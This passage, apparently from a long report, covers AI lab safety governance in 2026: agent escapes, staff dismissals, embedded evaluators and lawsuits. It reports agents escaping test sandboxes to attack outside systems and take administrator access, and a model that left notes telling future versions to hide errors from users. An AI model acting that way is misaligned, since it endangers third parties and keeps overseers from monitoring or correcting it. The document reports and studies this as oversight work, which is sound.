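But OpenAI stopped only after its controls had failed, whereas its Preparedness Framework was supposed to identify dangers in advance. The company also kept the decision about restarting for itself. Outsiders can't check whether it is "confident", and a board under commercial pressure could come to feel confident early. The pause on the most capable models was still in place on 29 October, according to the House Democrats' letter. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California's attorney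 general nevertheless sued the company in November, accusing it of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

### Similar trouble at Anthropic

On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also transferred engineers to security work.

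Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other systems. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had especially poor security but added that the other companies weren't much better.

The spread of these incidents across four companies makes it hard to blame any one way of organising a safety team. Anthropic organised its safety work quite differently from OpenAI, yet its models attacked outsiders during tests meant to make them safer. All four companies were giving agents more freedom to act on computers, and apparently none had made its test environments secure enough for that.

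### A letter about pace

Over the summer, staff at several major AI developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 394 OpenAI employees signed, and Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing".

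That was a big change from the eleven current and former OpenAI employees behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter. A company can dismiss eleven people as disgruntled much more easily than nearly four hundred, most of whom presumably meant to keep working there.

The demand was easier for managers to accept, however. The 2024 signatories had asked their own employers to change their rules on speaking out, whereas the pacing letter called for something no single company could deliver. Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing in September, which they could do without slowing down alone. The letter may have made a later agreement between companies easier by showing executives that many of their staff would support one, but it gave employees no way to enforce such an agreement.

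### Why people left

Some staff resigned, for different reasons. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic because he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. He planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *AI employee exits safety ethics* (2026).

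That same week Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and not to let them influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that these promises would weaken once the company depended on the money, and compared its path to Facebook's. Her complaint was about the business model rather than the danger of losing control of AI, so a simple count of "safety resignations" would group her with people who left for very different reasons.

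Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, told the Journal that METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him. He resigned publicly within days of reading it, saying that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were racing to build an AI capable of improving itself. His statement spread widely, and Amodei published his own call for a slower pace soon afterwards. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his equity in Anthropic had vested, which makes it harder to argue that he waited until he had made his money before objecting.

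Coxon objected to the AI race as a whole. He didn't reveal a broken rule or a hidden danger at Anthropic, so his resignation is better evidence of how a well-informed employee judged the situation than of any particular failure. The resignation did have an effect, though, because researchers had argued for pacing internally at the labs for months, and the chief executives publicly endorsed it only after he left.

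### David Robinson and the culture at OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he said he had led the writing of the safety reports the company published with each major launch. He oversaw reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*.

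Robinson agreed with other former staff that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough, but thought new rules or laws wouldn't fix this by themselves. He blamed the culture. His colleagues had been right, despite a lot of doubt, that bigger models would be more intelligent, and their success had made them extremely confident. They approached safety with what he called "unimpeded optimism" that they could solve each problem when it came up.

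This attitude leads to iterative deployment, a policy OpenAI had defended in 2025. Robinson thought the time for trial and error was over. He cited the July attack and the later failure of OpenAI's controls, and wrote that a company where such things could happen was the wrong place to grow minds that might become smarter than people.

Robinson asked for two changes, which Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* sets out. AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, such as nuclear power and aviation. And before they build much more capable systems, they need new science that can ensure models make safe choices when nobody is watching. The second change would mean a long delay if the science proved difficult, and he doesn't seem to have said how anyone would know it was ready.

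OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its real-time monitoring. These are sensible measures, but they don't really answer his point about culture, because he was criticising the habit of adding a monitor after an accident.

According to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, Robinson told Business Insider that he hadn't stayed to change things because his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for larger reforms. He also said he had come to think that companies needed pressure from outside as well as from within. Miles Brundage had made a similar judgement when he left in 2024.

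Some readers wanted anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on the essay. Robinson had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Readers are entitled to know about financial interests, but these interests have little bearing on his main evidence, because the incidents he cited were already public and OpenAI didn't deny them.

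### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on monitorability, which concerns how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Staff can read these steps for signs of a plan to cheat or break a rule, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A model built to do more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but people would have much less to read.

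Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper in which they and co-authors from several large labs argued that developers should preserve this kind of visibility. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people couldn't see. It resembled one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to the Hindustan Times, Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed the draft with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing the draft.

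Korbak met Greenblatt through METR's inquiry. OpenAI had named Korbak to the team that worked with METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. The two men communicated through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story "confused", though he also worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. A week later managers dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at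 2 p.m.

The company and the researchers describe what happened very differently:

| Subject | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information. Raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. | They followed the working norms of the time, and nobody gave them a written explanation. |
| Contact with Greenblatt | OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason. | The contact was part of their jobs, and disappearing messages are a normal security precaution. |
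| The leak about Astra | Investigators suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni. | They weren't the source, and the article damaged their own work. Greenblatt also denies leaking. |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself wasn't a problem. | Managers told Wang that repeated access was the reason. She had asked to lose it, and reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. |

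### Unwritten rules

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along. Staff had long consulted outside safety organisations with their managers' encouragement. The three argued that if someone could be dismissed in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone left at the company would have to guess what was allowed.

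They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, keep its models monitorable, and write down how employees may work with outside organisations. Unlike the "Right to Warn" signatories, they didn't ask for protection for people who disclose company secrets.

OpenAI responded the next day. It said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three violated clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also called their conduct a "significant breach of trust", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

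Both sides may be partly right about the rules. A general ban on sharing confidential information can be clear and still leave staff unsure what they may tell an outside investigator. Korbak was in that position during METR's inquiry, because his job was to help outsiders understand events that OpenAI regarded as sensitive. A written list of permitted subjects and approved channels would have protected him and made a real breach much easier to prove.

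OpenAI had legitimate reasons to worry about leaks. Leaked details of a model's design could save a competitor months of work and spread the less readable designs that the three researchers opposed. Anthropic also told its staff not to share model architectures with METR when it gave METR's people wide access that autumn. Self-deleting messages leave an investigator with very little to check and an innocent employee with very little to offer in defence.

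Still, the public evidence against the researchers is thin. OpenAI hasn't said what information they mishandled or who received it. Its position on Wang is particularly hard to follow. Wang says managers cited access as the reason for dismissing her, but OpenAI's spokeswoman had no objection to that access. Achiam, who has left the company, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information could justify such a drastic and damaging step, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little, according to 凤凰网.

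Nobody has proved that OpenAI was retaliating. The three researchers had argued for more outside access and against designs that some colleagues may have wanted to pursue, which would give the company a motive. But the sequence of events also fits an ordinary leak inquiry, which started after a news story about a closely guarded secret. Some senior people held the same views as the three, including Pachocki, who kept his job. No document has become public that connects the dismissals to the researchers' opinions or shows that any of them passed on secrets.

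The effect on other staff is just as hard to measure. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it to a reporter. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

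### Questions from Congress

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was serious enough to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

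The members called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside group. The researchers' own account doesn't go that far. They deny sharing anything confidential and say they were doing their jobs. If the public sees the case as whistleblowing, OpenAI could defend itself simply by showing that the three broke a confidentiality rule, and their complaint that the rule was unclear would be easier to overlook.

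The members had a stronger case on the earlier warnings. Casar had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and the company's reply on 31 August didn't mention the two employees who had emailed its executives about monitoring. The members now asked Altman to promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. He was not legally required to answer their letter or do what it asked.

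## Outside assessors, report cards and lawsuits, 2024 to 2026

The House Democrats had to rely on OpenAI to answer their letter. Other outsiders have graded the labs on the evidence they could collect, negotiated for access to the companies, or sued them.

### The AI Safety Index

A nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks has issued four report cards on AI companies since December 2024. The latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July and grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

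- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how well a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- Current harms (9): how safely its existing products behave.
- Safety frameworks (4): its frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.
- Existential safety (4): its plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.
- Governance and accountability (4): its structure, and how it treats whistleblowers.
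- Information sharing (10): what it discloses about its models and practices.

The institute's staff gather evidence on each company from research papers, policies, news reports and the documents companies publish with their models. They also survey the companies. Five of the nine completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

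Seven volunteer reviewers then give each company a letter grade in every domain. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who commented on OpenAI's release policy in 2025. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

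The three long-run mission labs received these overall grades:

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| July 2026 | C+ | C | C |

United Nations University pointed out that even the best company in the first edition needed to improve a lot. Meta failed that year, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*, but had risen to a D+ by July 2026. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell from a D to an F between the last two editions.

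OpenAI's drop in 2026 probably means very little, because its average score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of the 2.7 it needed for a B−. Larger gaps, such as the one between these three labs and the companies that failed, are more informative.

Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability in July 2026, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. The other four companies failed. The reviewers' advice concerned who can stop a release. They wanted OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. They also asked Anthropic to return to its earlier promise to pause.

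Companies scored lowest on existential safety, where none got above a D+. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it safely.

### What the grades can measure

The index relies largely on what companies choose to disclose. All four companies that ignored the 2026 survey received a D− or an F. Some of them may well have deserved those grades, but a reviewer who finds no evidence of a safety team at xAI can't be sure that xAI doesn't have one.

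A company can present its work in the best light when it answers a survey. In 2025, OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by listing government institutes and research groups that had worked with it, and said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). This reply is some evidence of who had access, but much weaker evidence of whether a bad result would have delayed the launch.

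The index's grade for OpenAI was a poor guide to the July attack on Hugging Face, though its reviewers had given the company good advice. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, and the reviewers had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The institute had also published the reviewers' advice that OpenAI should assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely, rather than afterwards.

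The institute isn't neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it says the index is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. Several reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". People with these views may grade harshly, but that would affect the grades more than the ranking, in which Anthropic has come first in every edition.

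eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the results to compare how companies are governed, since they don't certify that any particular model is safe. Checking the models, and how staff train and use them, requires access that the reviewers didn't have.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Labs have usually given outside evaluators a nearly finished model, and the evaluators send it questions through an interface and report what they find. Some have had less than a week to test it before the release, while others have had more than 20 working days.

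*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that evaluating only finished models misses much of the danger, because risk also depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so an evaluator who waited for the finished product would have started work after the attack.

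A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless until its developer released it. Evaluators therefore need to examine the model's internal workings and training as well as its answers.

OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Assessors can use the training records to find out when such notes first appeared and whether the training rewarded them. If they can only question the final model, they may never learn that the notes existed.

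An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with some of an employee's access. The assessor can see more than an evaluator working from outside, and can read secret material on the company's own machines, which is safer than sending copies out. Apollo Research adds that an independent group could examine sensitive details and publish only its conclusion. This would let a lab prove a safety claim without revealing its methods to competitors.

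Apollo concedes that developers know their own training runs far better than an outsider could. But it argues that looking for hidden, hostile plans in a model takes a different skill from building the model, and that evaluators could develop this skill by working with many companies. Apollo would benefit from such work, but its concession makes the argument easier to trust.

Short time on site limited METR's inquiry into the July attack. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt had two days there at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

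### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called for embedded evaluators first, then coordination between companies on the speed of development, and finally cooperation between countries. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would match it. Altman said outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed support for embedding outside evaluators.

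More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations quickly signed an open letter on how labs should embed outside evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September, asks labs to choose evaluators that no AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with the labs. It also says that payment must not depend on the findings, that each lab should host several organisations with different expertise, and that evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose the terms they worked under.

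GovAI's paper, three days later, recommends that assessments start with three subjects: how a lab monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear way to take a serious problem to someone with power.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around specific claims. For example, a lab might state that its training doesn't reward a model for resisting control, and the assessors would try to confirm or disprove that claim. This makes it harder for a lab to answer with a general account of its good practices. But if the lab chooses the claims, it can leave out the awkward ones.

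On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* described commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

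The accord covers more companies than the pledges Amodei and Altman made, but it is weaker. An auditor can assess safety controls from documents and interviews the company arranges, while someone with employee-like access can look for problems the company didn't think to mention. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI had to show what it had promised.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic reached its first full agreement on 15 October, after difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

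Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

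METR doesn't need approval to publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic can require METR to remove a few defined kinds of information. If METR disagrees with a deletion, it may say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the deleted information. A lab could still hide a detail this way, but the public would be much more likely to learn that something had been removed.

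Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators examine a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

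Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks host teams of examiners who follow decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The American nuclear industry has sent about 20 people to inspect a single site. METR's team also has to keep up with thousands of Anthropic employees while designing its own tests.

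Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none. Six people can find serious problems in the areas they examine but can't give much assurance about the rest. Bank examiners also work for a government and can't lose their jobs for displeasing the bank, whereas Anthropic chose METR and either can end the agreement.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four organisations have different tasks and quite different terms.

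Apollo Research is looking for subversion, meaning a model secretly working against the people who are supposed to control it or its successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on related research, so its people know the subject and the company well.

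Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.

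Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. Its researchers will study what happens inside models during training and help OpenAI fix problems. ITPro notes that the main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It could be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives outsiders less reason for confidence than an independent assessment would.

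The three most detailed sets of terms compare like this:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and records | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff see them, but no model architecture | Agreed models and versions from during training, with relevant code, data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and records |
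| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI chooses them, but Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Publishing | No approval needed | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

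Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most open of the announcements. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access at any time. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

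The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because the main reason to put evaluators inside a lab was to examine models before release. Transluce can do this but can't tell the public what it finds. It will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, and it can take disputes about access directly to the committee. An outside report could make the committee's veto more useful.

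Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about publishing information from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a fortnight, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

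### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce said it did not receive employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but he concluded that the programme didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI had presented it as supporting the White House Accord and hadn't mentioned the pledge. OpenAI's work may well satisfy the accord, which asked for less than the pledge did.

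The most important disputed restriction is the one on contact with staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

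OpenAI's recent history supports her view. Two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack. An assessor with the right access might have heard about the problem from them or read their messages. But managers are unlikely to put the staff most critical of them on an approved list, and employees who saw three safety researchers lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts may hesitate to volunteer. Still, an approved list gives the people on it clear permission to talk, which those researchers said they had lacked.

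Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and set different terms for each. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the work it had agreed with METR would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

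OpenAI replied to NPR that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. It said assessors could ask to speak to people outside the approved list and could request statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

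The lack of standards is a reasonable explanation for starting with pilots. It is a weaker explanation for why the pilots fell short of Altman's promise, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. Differences in security might justify some extra caution, but they don't explain why an assessor already working on OpenAI's premises should need permission to talk to a researcher there.

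OpenAI's relationship with Apollo may already be strained. In November, Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", and reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. A single report from a small outlet is weak evidence of a falling-out. Apollo has the right to describe its limits publicly, so it can explain what happened.

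OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access. They haven't settled the details.

### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

An assessor can embarrass a lab but, unlike a court, can't order it to do anything. A court can act only if someone with the right to sue brings a claim the law recognises. Musk, one of OpenAI's first donors, sued the company and its leaders in 2024. He argued that he had donated to a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the public's benefit, and that they had betrayed this purpose by building a business.

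In March 2025 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case awaited trial. She thought it was debatable whether the founders' emails and other communications amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. That uncertainty is the main obstacle to enforcing a founding mission. OpenAI's 2015 statement described an aim to the world at large without promising anything to a particular donor. A donor who wants an enforceable promise would do better to get a signed agreement saying what the money is for.

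Attorneys general are in a stronger position, as those of California and Delaware showed when OpenAI restructured in 2025.

### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day the company announced its embedded assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the nonprofit foundation that is supposed to oversee its safety. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta makes them on "information and belief", which means he thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them.

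Bonta blames the July attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find security flaws and attack networks by themselves, and that it deliberately removed or left out safeguards while training and experimenting with them. He says it then tested the models in an environment with known weaknesses. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and argues that talk of rogue AI distracts from the company's decisions.

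OpenAI has already admitted that it responded too slowly to some early signs. Bonta alleges that for several weeks staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He also notes that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been minor, so the count alone is a poor measure of harm. But Bonta describes several serious ones, including intrusions into foreign government databases of health information and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which its agents gained administrator-level access. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies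 of a few dozen messages.

The claims rest on two California laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, when it was breaking its own internal policies. Private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property, but the attorney general doesn't have to. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which would be trivial for OpenAI unless a court counted a very large number of them.

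The second law concerns public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. California courts have applied it to lead paint in homes. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He wants an injunction and an order to abate the nuisance, or remove its cause. These orders could affect OpenAI much more than the fines, because a judge could require better containment and monitoring and punish the company for disobeying.

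Bonta can use OpenAI's safety promises against it under the first law even though they were voluntary. This gives labs a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer or vaguer ones. The nuisance claim doesn't create the same incentive, since it depends on the danger OpenAI's testing poses to other people, whatever the company told them.
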